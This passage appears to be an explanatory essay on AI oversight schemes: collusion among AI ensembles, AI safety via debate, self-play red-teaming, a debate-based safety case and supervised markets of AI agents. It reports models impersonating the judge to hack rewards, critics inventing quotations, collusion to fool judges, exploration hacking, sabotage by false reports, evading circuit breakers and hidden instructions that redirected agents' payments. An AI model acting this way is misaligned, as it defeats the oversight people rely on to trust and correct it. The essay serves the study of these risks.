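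The second premise challenges Drexler's conditions. If the systems can work out how the others will behave, they don't need to send messages or build trust over repeated encounters. Yudkowsky used the third premise to argue that the arrangement was unnecessary, because if people could predict AI systems well enough to bargain with them, they could bargain with one instead of twenty.

Some participants doubted that people would be shut out so completely. If a few of the twenty AIs were even partly aligned with human interests, they might prefer humans as allies and form a coalition against the rest. That's possible, but it assumes some success at alignment, the problem the ensemble was supposed to make less urgent. Even if the coalition won, it might treat people kindly without leaving them in charge.

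Yudkowsky had another objection that doesn't depend on collusion. A system that criticises other AIs has to think about minds, rivals and deception. He thought it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build one system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds at all, as Drexler's critics would have to.

### Drexler's reply

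As part of his reply, Drexler argues that an example of a design that would fail doesn't count against him, because he claims that some designs would prevent collusion. To rule out his approach, someone would have to show that practically every possible design fails. In the 2019 report, Drexler quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2015 that nobody had explicitly made the argument that collusion would be robust, and that this argument rested on many implicit assumptions.

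The logic is correct, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to build. A company can accept that a safe ensemble is possible without knowing whether it has built one. Another participant told Drexler that collusion among copies seemed reasonably likely and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler granted that such likelihoods matter, and pointed out that ensembles can be used alongside efforts to make each system trustworthy.

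In a footnote in the report, Drexler considers the worst case, in which each system is clever enough to work out from almost no information that other superintelligent systems exist. He argues that each would also work out that many of the others differ from itself and that some are judges or competitors, and would conclude that collusion was risky. But this argument works only if collusion really is risky. If Yudkowsky is right that the systems can predict one another's cooperation, they would work out that it's safe.

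Drexler also rejects the picture of twenty minds looking for a better deal. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved minds, and that AI has a different origin. A translation system may be superhuman at its job and have no use for a share of the universe. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from stronger systems six months later. Drexler answered that supposedly weak systems could be superb at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences in advance, which would limit the effect of anything dangerous systems planned. This answers the question, but it makes safety depend on building the defences in time.

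### Why two systems may be worse than twenty

A middle view is that large, carefully designed ensembles may resist collusion, but two very capable systems in an unconstrained game probably won't. The usual example of such a game is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides.

Suppose each system gains 100 if all of them keep silent about a plot. If any system informs, it receives 50 and the silent ones get nothing. Each system expects any other to keep silent with 95% probability. With two systems, silence has an expected value of 95, so neither informs. With twenty systems that decide independently, the chance that the other nineteen all keep silent is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The expected value of silence falls to about 38, so each system does better by informing and receiving 50.

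But if the nineteen reason so similarly that they either all keep silent or all talk, the chance that they keep silent and the plot holds returns to 95%. Yudkowsky's second premise is in effect that clever systems will reason this similarly. As with the critics' blind spot, using twenty systems helps only if they don't all behave the same way.

Drexler's conditions are meant to keep the systems apart. They seem most convincing for a system that sees one question, has no memory and has little information about who will check its answer, because it would have very little basis for predicting what the others will do. They are less convincing for language models that were trained on the same books and have general information about how companies train and monitor them. The middle view is probably right about current technology, but "large" has to mean a large number of independent decisions,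 and buying more copies of a system doesn't add to that number.

### General agents and narrow services

A safe ensemble won't help if nobody wants to buy it. A questioner at the 2018 talk asked whether a system with both general learning and all-round competence would be more competitive than separate services. A single integrated agent might have the advantage because it would need no handovers, could keep track of the whole task and would cost less to develop. In the LessWrong discussion, someone compared building ensembles to designing an organism from scratch, and training a general model to breeding animals.

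Drexler answered that agents were useful, but customers wanted particular tasks done. He didn't think of organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of tennis-playing robots as one task, and he asked what reward could train one system in all three. In the 2019 report, he added that no single service needs every skill, and that a general ability to develop new services gives customers everything they would want from a general agent. He expected AI systems to consist of many specialised parts, as a self-driving car combines vision, planning and speech. Even so, he thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because many people dream of doing so and good AI services would make it easier.

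The specialised parts have turned out to be far more general than this suggests. Language models learned organic chemistry and ancient Greek together, largely by predicting text, although playing tennis still requires other systems. In 2026, a typical coding agent from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic uses one general model to interpret the request, plan the work, edit the files, run the tests and read the results. For larger jobs, it may give parts of the work to other instances of the same model, with narrower instructions. Andon Labs likewise had a single model run each vending business.

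Yet these products have some of the structure Drexler wanted. A programmer can set a task and review the changes before accepting them. Some products ask permission before risky steps, and OpenAI has a separate model review its internal coding agents' sessions. General models made this division of labour easier, because a company can create a critic by writing new instructions. Drexler similarly says that one language model can readily play many roles.

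The economic objection seems right about the models but only partly right about the products built from them. Integrated, general models have beaten collections of narrow ones for most office and programming work, but customers still like tasks with limits and being able to say no. As the commenter on *The Open Agency Model* observed, time and budget limits don't require an ensemble, since a developer can impose them on a single agent too.

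Companies have much less commercial incentive to create the conditions that disrupt collusion. Instances of one model share a history, and in a coding agent they usually also share files and a record of earlier steps, because this makes the product work better. A company that uses another instance of its own model to review the code separates the proposer from the critic, but both may still miss the same errors.

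## Debate, a training method that sets two models against each other

Debate is a training method in which two copies of a model argue about a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training makes each copy better at winning. Each gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's arguments.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. Training on people's ratings works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. The three hoped that someone who couldn't judge an answer directly could still judge an argument about it.

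### One question about a 600-page contract

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. They may choose the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

Suppose a builder adds a steel surcharge to an invoice, and the client wants to know whether their 600-page contract allows it. Alice, the first debater, says it doesn't, because clause 4 fixes the price. Bob answers that clause 212 lets the builder pass on price rises for any material in Schedule F. Alice replies that steel isn't on the original list, and Bob replies that Amendment 3 added it. Alice then says that the amendment needs the client's signature and that the signature line on page 588 is blank. Bob can now win only by denying this, so the judge checks page 588.

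The judge has checked one line and trusted the debaters about much else. She did not confirm that clause 212 says what Bob claimed, but Alice could have won immediately by showing that he had misquoted it. If both copies missed a clause on page 301 that made the signature unnecessary, the judge would not hear about it and would confidently reach the wrong verdict.

Training repeats such games many times and makes the model more likely to choose the moves that won. Because human time is expensive, a model that has learned to predict people's verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, customers need only the opening answer, because the model should have learned to open with answers that survive attack. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

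### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much computing they need, to show how much debate could widen the range of questions a judge can decide. Their judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is 2, for example, doubling the question's length quadruples the running time.

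Such a program can answer some questions alone. With one powerful adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a finished sudoku. A second adviser who argues against the first extends its reach further. If *q* is the question and *H* is the judge, Alice wins a debate with one statement each when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, Alice can make a statement *x* such that the judge sides with her whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Longer debates add more of these alternating steps. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

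Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Say Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits that range into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second figure. She then claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks the last pair, which leaves her claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, but a hundred splits would be enough to trace a false count of the primes among them to a single number.

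Bob has to know at every step which half contains the lie, and in the theorem he always does, because both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem also assumes a judge who never misapplies the rules, and it doesn't show that training will produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worried about human judges in particular, because people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion.

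*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But someone must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

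### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate in which people were both the debaters and the judges, with questions that included a set on physics. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team found remedies for most of them. For ambiguous wording, for instance, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can later ask the copy what it meant.

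Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even when both know that the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge. But as far as they could tell, it was possible to build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

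The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, checking ten steps at random will find the false one 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge sees only true steps, just as she would if the argument were sound.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She gains only if she is right, in proportion to the size of Bob's error.

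Take a claim with 100 parts, one of them false, where neither debater knows which. Bob can rate each part 99% likely and still rate the whole claim as almost certainly false, since one false part is enough to sink it. If Alice picks a part at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 when the part is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

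so hiding the flaw earns her nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to guess the false part, and he would have been wrong 99 times in 100.

This also rules out some honest arguments. If all 100 parts are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them, a dishonest Bob can give the same figures, and Alice gains only 0.01 by correcting one. The method can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility as *ρ*. If the chance of error in each part is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. The argument that needs all 100 parts has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to change. They contrast this with a review in which two-thirds of studies favour a drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared,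 so *ρ* is 4.

Fragile arguments don't let a liar win, but they make the method less useful and may make training hard. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the splitting and the last round is worth at most 1. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for the drug review and 1/100,000,000 for the fragile argument. The second would be very hard to distinguish from training noise. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

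### Experiments with weaker judges

The 2018 paper included one small experiment. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters took turns choosing six pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

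These results depended on making the liar name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debaters in this game also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

Later experiments used text but still hid something from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate made the judge more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and others, extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images. When the judge could see what the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger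 Models*, suggest that part of the gain in the story experiments came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. The same limit applies to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, but the judge could see the stories only through the debaters' quotations.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with judges who could see everything the debaters saw. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which only the proposer argues for its solution. Debate improved the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other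 two. The gain was 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and the older Opus 4.5 judged.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Because the critic was free to agree and both debaters could win, the results are better evidence for having a capable second reviewer than for making the models compete.

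Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so participants started below chance and ended slightly above it. When several participants' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

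AI judges in the same study often started with much higher scores, and the effects were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve their verdicts. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

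### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

All of these judges saw each argument once. In training, a model faces the same judge many thousands of times and can learn its weaknesses. It may then earn high scores without doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested at Google DeepMind whether an opponent would prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on an AI judge's verdicts.)

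The researchers used competition mathematics so that they could check final answers against known ones, but they kept the known answers out of debate training. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If she got six of the votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

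Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her scores kept rising while her accuracy fell. She added comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, and then stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

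(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about the two extra points, and that seems right. Debate is meant for tasks without known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials he won almost every game because the judge favoured long critiques, so the researchers limited his critiques to 150 words. They also told him to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference in the end because he was still rewarded for objecting. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capitals. Letting Alice reply made this weaker judge more reliable but didn't help the ordinary one.

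Kenton and colleagues now think that a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They say concurrent work by Wells and others found the same problem, where answers improved but the critic won by raising spurious objections.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they tolerate some of this. Only Alice's first answer matters once training ends, so Bob can argue his case regardless of its merits, as a defence attorney would. But the word limit may stop him from explaining a subtle error, which is where a weak judge needs the most help. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. This is awkward for the central claim of 2018, because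 recognising a lie is of little use in a debate if the debater can't convince the judge that it is one.

The same researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test. A written instruction is probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired for itself.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

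In another training game, the models exchange attacks and defences instead of arguments. *Red-teaming* means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour to find its weaknesses. In *self-play red-teaming*, an attacker model writes prompts designed to get harmful answers, and a defender model learns to resist them. The attacker then learns to beat the improved defence, and the cycle repeats.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. Its defenders improved a further 17.33% in robustness over defenders trained against a fixed attacker. They also did better on a test of general helpfulness, which suggests that they weren't just refusing more requests. Self-RedTeam's attackers found more varied attacks than those trained against a fixed defender, which kept returning to a few similar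 ones. The method also produced large gains in a version of Llama 3.1 that began with almost no safety behaviour.

Judging is usually simpler in this game than in a debate, because instructions for making a weapon are easier to recognise than a subtle error in a proof. But the defender only practises against attacks that the attacker can generate, and if both come from the same model, they may miss the same attacks. The game also does little to make a model honest about its own work.

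### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* sets out a developer's reasons, with evidence, for thinking a system safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

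1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, one copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report before the developers reset the data centre. If the agent wrote 200 reports a year and 1% were false, the company would have to survive two false reports. A firm whose AI agent pays its bills might not survive two large false payments.

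The first claim is hard to establish because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strong moves so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as giving Bob extra training while Alice stays fixed and seeing whether her reward drops. But they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee. The second claim requires good enough human judgements and a debate method that defeats obfuscated arguments. For the method, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem has since been corrected. They don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet.

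Collusion could also undermine the case, since debate uses only two players and often gives both roles to the same model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. So they want to start debate training while a model is still well-behaved enough not to collude, and to keep rewarding it for exposing its opponent.

### The record of use

Google DeepMind has trained a capable model by debate, but its paper and blog post present the work as research, and neither names a released model trained this way. They also provide no evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic has done. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so a released model could have been trained partly by debate without outsiders knowing.

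The paper gives several technical reasons for caution. The researchers tested debate only on mathematics with answers they could check, and a persuasive but wrong argument may be harder to recognise in questions of taste or values. The researchers still need the word limit to keep Bob from taking over. Debate also takes more training steps than using a judge alone and complicates the software.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to judge the training of their successors, because a single attempt at a task may run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for people to review quickly. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when something went wrong. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the verdicts came from people or from models trained to predict people's verdicts. So far, though, Carro and colleagues have found that debate helps human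 judges more consistently than it helps AI judges.

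## Google DeepMind's proposal for supervised markets of AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose that AI agents trade with one another in supervised markets whose rules make harmful behaviour difficult and expensive. Such a market could hold millions of agents with different owners, whereas a debate needs only two copies of a model and a judge. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe the economy they expect such agents to form. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, December 2025) turned the idea into a safety plan.

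### General ability from many lesser agents

If AGI arrives as one system, its developer can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it could instead emerge from a network of agents that each lack general ability but can buy or borrow one another's skills. They call this *patchwork AGI*. For example, one agent might accept an order for a financial report on a company and assign the work to other agents, which find the company's filings, extract the revenue figures and write code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

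Tomašev and colleagues' argument that a patchwork of agents could reach AGI first is mostly economic. Few jobs justify the cost of the best available model, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and need software to send each job to the right one. General models have already weakened Drexler's similar prediction about AI services. Tomašev and colleagues also cite tests in which most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That figure is out of date, since METR, which runs those tests, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in 2026. Stronger individual models make it less likely that a patchwork will reach AGI first, but strong agents will also trade with each other, and the proposed rules would apply equally to them.

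A patchwork AGI could form without anyone noticing, because developers would not find it by testing their own models. A better program for assigning work could also quickly make the whole network more capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of them can solve alone, and for clusters that keep working together. The patchwork might even include people, whom the agents hire for narrow jobs while the agents choose the goals.

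### What happens if nobody designs the market

*Virtual Agent Economies* classifies markets of AI agents by whether people build them on purpose or let them grow by accident, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. The paper predicts an accidental and very permeable economy unless someone intervenes.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed suddenly, and the usual explanation is that automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. A similar crash among AI agents that book freight or buy electricity could hurt businesses that have never used an agent.

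Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the wider economy from the agents' market, because regulators could limit the currency's exchange for ordinary money. They also consider giving each user's agent the same starting amount to bid for shared resources such as computing time. This would prevent richer users from simply outbidding everyone else, although a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

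No single company can decide how permeable the economy will be. A firm that kept its own agents in a closed market would lose business to firms whose agents traded freely, and the wider economy would be hardly any safer.

### Four layers of rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* arranges its protections in four layers, because its authors doubt that any single measure will be enough.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
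|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the terms on which agents deal with each other | Gates, identities, deposits, charges for harm, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Sets a minimum standard for every agent | Alignment, resistance to attack, a reliable off switch |
| Monitoring and oversight | Looks for problems the rules didn't anticipate | Risk tracking, mock attacks, human investigators |
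| Regulation | Brings in authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Suppose someone sends a payments agent an invoice doctored to include a hidden instruction. A robust agent ignores the instruction. If the agent follows it, a gate may hold the payment, and if the payment gets through, a monitor may flag the new supplier and the unusual amount. After that, the law determines who pays for the loss.

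Agents in this market compete for customers, but unlike agents in Brin's scheme or in a debate, they have no particular reason to expose one another. That job falls mostly to overseers. Competition is still useful in other ways. Tomašev and colleagues want limits on how much power or computing any group of agents can accumulate, so that none can dominate the market or resist correction. They also favor having licensed auditors and insurers compete to certify agents, with insurers charging more for risky ones. An auditor that competes for customers may be tempted to go easy on them, so the licensing authority would have to check the auditors as well.

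### Gates, and the people who watch them

Insulation means controlling what enters and leaves the market. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the open web, and people would approve payments, code and messages before these had any effect outside.

A completely sealed market would be the safest but nearly useless, because its value comes from affecting the world, and any channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the *leakage problem*. They have no general solution and recommend trying different designs on narrow, controllable tasks first.

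Human approval soon becomes impractical. If agents make 10,000 payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the volume may be too great for people to handle, and that a very capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate them.

The earlier paper proposes tiers of oversight to save human attention for the difficult cases. Automated overseers flag suspicious activity, other automated systems freeze accounts and gather evidence, and people decide only the most serious or unusual disputes. If 1% of 10,000 payments reach a person and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes 50 minutes. No person checks the other 9,900, so the market's safety depends mostly on the automated overseers. If the overseers run on models similar to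 those behind the agents they watch, they may miss the same things the agents miss.

### Identity, reputation and deposits

The market would record each agent's link to its legal owner in a central directory, under a cryptographic key. An agent that creates another would have to pass on this link, so that the new agent also has a responsible owner. Brin's scheme ties an AI to a computer, while this one ties it to an owner whom a court can fine, however many copies the agent makes.

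An owner could still register many agents and pass them off as independent, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. For benefits meant for individual people, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests requiring proof, such as an iris scan, that a unique human is behind each claim. That wouldn't help much in ordinary trade, because a company may have good reasons to run a thousand agents.

An agent's reputation would rest on signed statements. After an honest sale, a marketplace could issue the seller's agent a digital certificate, and later buyers could check the signature. An agent could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent might prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget to a seller who would then raise the price.

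A valid signature shows who issued a certificate, but the issuer may have been wrong or dishonest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in *oracles*, which bring outside data into blockchain programs. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

A good reputation is valuable only to an agent that expects to keep trading. Suppose an agent earns a profit of 1 per task, expects to do 50 more tasks, and will certainly be expelled if it steals. It would lose by stealing 40 but gain by stealing 60. If it must also leave a deposit of 20, stealing would forfeit 70 in total, so stealing 60 is no longer profitable. Deposits are especially useful for new agents, which have no reputation to lose, and for agents whose owners are about to leave the market. But they tie up money, since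 an owner whose agents handle 1,000 risky tasks at once, with a deposit of 20 on each, must set aside 20,000.

A forfeited deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. A program could make the transfer, but an overseer would still have to decide whether the harm came from malice or carelessness rather than bad luck.

### When the careless agent is cheaper

Suppose a careful agent costs 1.10 a task because it checks its work, while a careless one costs 1.00. Buyers will choose the careless one if the two seem equally good or if someone else will bear the damage, which creates pressure to skip safety checks. Tomašev and colleagues call this pressure *adverse selection*. Economists use the term for markets in which poor products drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

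Their remedy is to charge agents for the harm they impose on others, which economists call a *Pigouvian tax*. Say the careful agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 20, and the careless one has a 1% chance. If each pays its expected harm, the order reverses:

| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the task | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Expected harm | 0.1% × 20 = 0.02 | 1% × 20 = 0.20 |
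| Total | 1.12 | 1.20 |

The careful agent is now cheaper for the buyer, without a ban on the careless one. But this only works if the charge is roughly right. If the market's operator thinks the possible loss is 10 instead of 20, the totals become 1.11 for the careful agent and 1.10 for the careless one, and buyers go back to the careless agent. The same happens if the operator collects the full 20 after an accident but learns of only half the accidents. An operator that can't tell the agents apart might charge both the average expected harm of 0.11. The totals would then be 1.21 and 1.11, so the careless agent would be cheaper by 0.10, the same as before the charge.

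Tomašev and colleagues also propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. The certificates help when the buyer would suffer the loss, since paying 0.10 extra avoids an expected harm of 0.18. When a stranger would suffer it, the buyer needs another reason to pay, such as a charge or a legal requirement.

The authors concede that the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance. Their example is much simpler, a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises the more its text resembles what is already there. Even this fee could discourage useful text, because two independent reports of the same fact look repetitive but make the fact more credible. The authors acknowledge that some repetition can be useful and that each kind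 of problem would need its own way of valuing information. Pricing the harm from a bad medical recommendation or a leaked trade secret would be far harder.

The paper also discusses a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. At 0.001 a message, an agent that sends a million messages pays 1,000, while one that sends ten pays 0.01. The tax would discourage spam and high-speed haggling, but it would also charge a careful agent for asking an extra question.

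### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges sometimes halt trading when prices move too fast, and the agent market would have similar *circuit breakers*. One could be triggered if transactions suddenly jumped, or if a group of agents took over most of the computing power or invented new tools unusually quickly. The response might be higher fees or slower access for a few agents. In an emergency, the market could pause all nonessential activity until overseers understood the cause.

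Agents can learn to avoid a fixed trigger. If the limit is 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent can make 990, and so can a hundred of its partners. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and to stay secret, much as auditors don't announce which accounts they will examine. The secrecy makes sense, but owners trying to comply would struggle to stay under a limit they don't know, and dishonest owners would pay well for a leak. Secrecy also gives the people who run the market a lot of discretion.

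### Experiments in simulated markets

These proposals assume that agents respond sensibly to prices, reputations and rules. Several research groups have built simulated markets in which language models buy and sell, but none of the markets described here includes deposits or charges for harm.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project by Microsoft with Arizona State University, gave each customer and each business its own agent. In the larger markets, 100 customers looked for Mexican food or building work among 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay, with the goal of getting everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, but agents did worse when they had to search for themselves.

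Raising the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Agents also tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This is a serious problem for the careful agent in the earlier example, because safety checks take time. If the buyer has already paid someone else, the careful agent loses the sale even though its total of 1.12 would otherwise beat 1.20.

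The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others hid instructions telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards also fooled the smaller models, which supports using certificates that software can verify. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment could not show whether reputation would have helped.

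Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested reputation in a market where buyers can't judge what they need, as in car repair. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four GPT-5.1 buyers. Each buyer had either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds.

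In single encounters with no rules, buyers stayed away unless the researchers had told the sellers to maximise everyone's combined earnings. Every buyer returned when a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem. When the same agents met for 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all the buyers returned even without liability, but sellers usually still cheated them. The buyers paid attention to price and ignored the sellers' incentives. They often pushed the price of the expensive treatment to between 4 and 6, although it cost 6 to provide. At a price of 5, a seller earns 3 by giving the cheap treatment and loses 1 by giving the expensive one.

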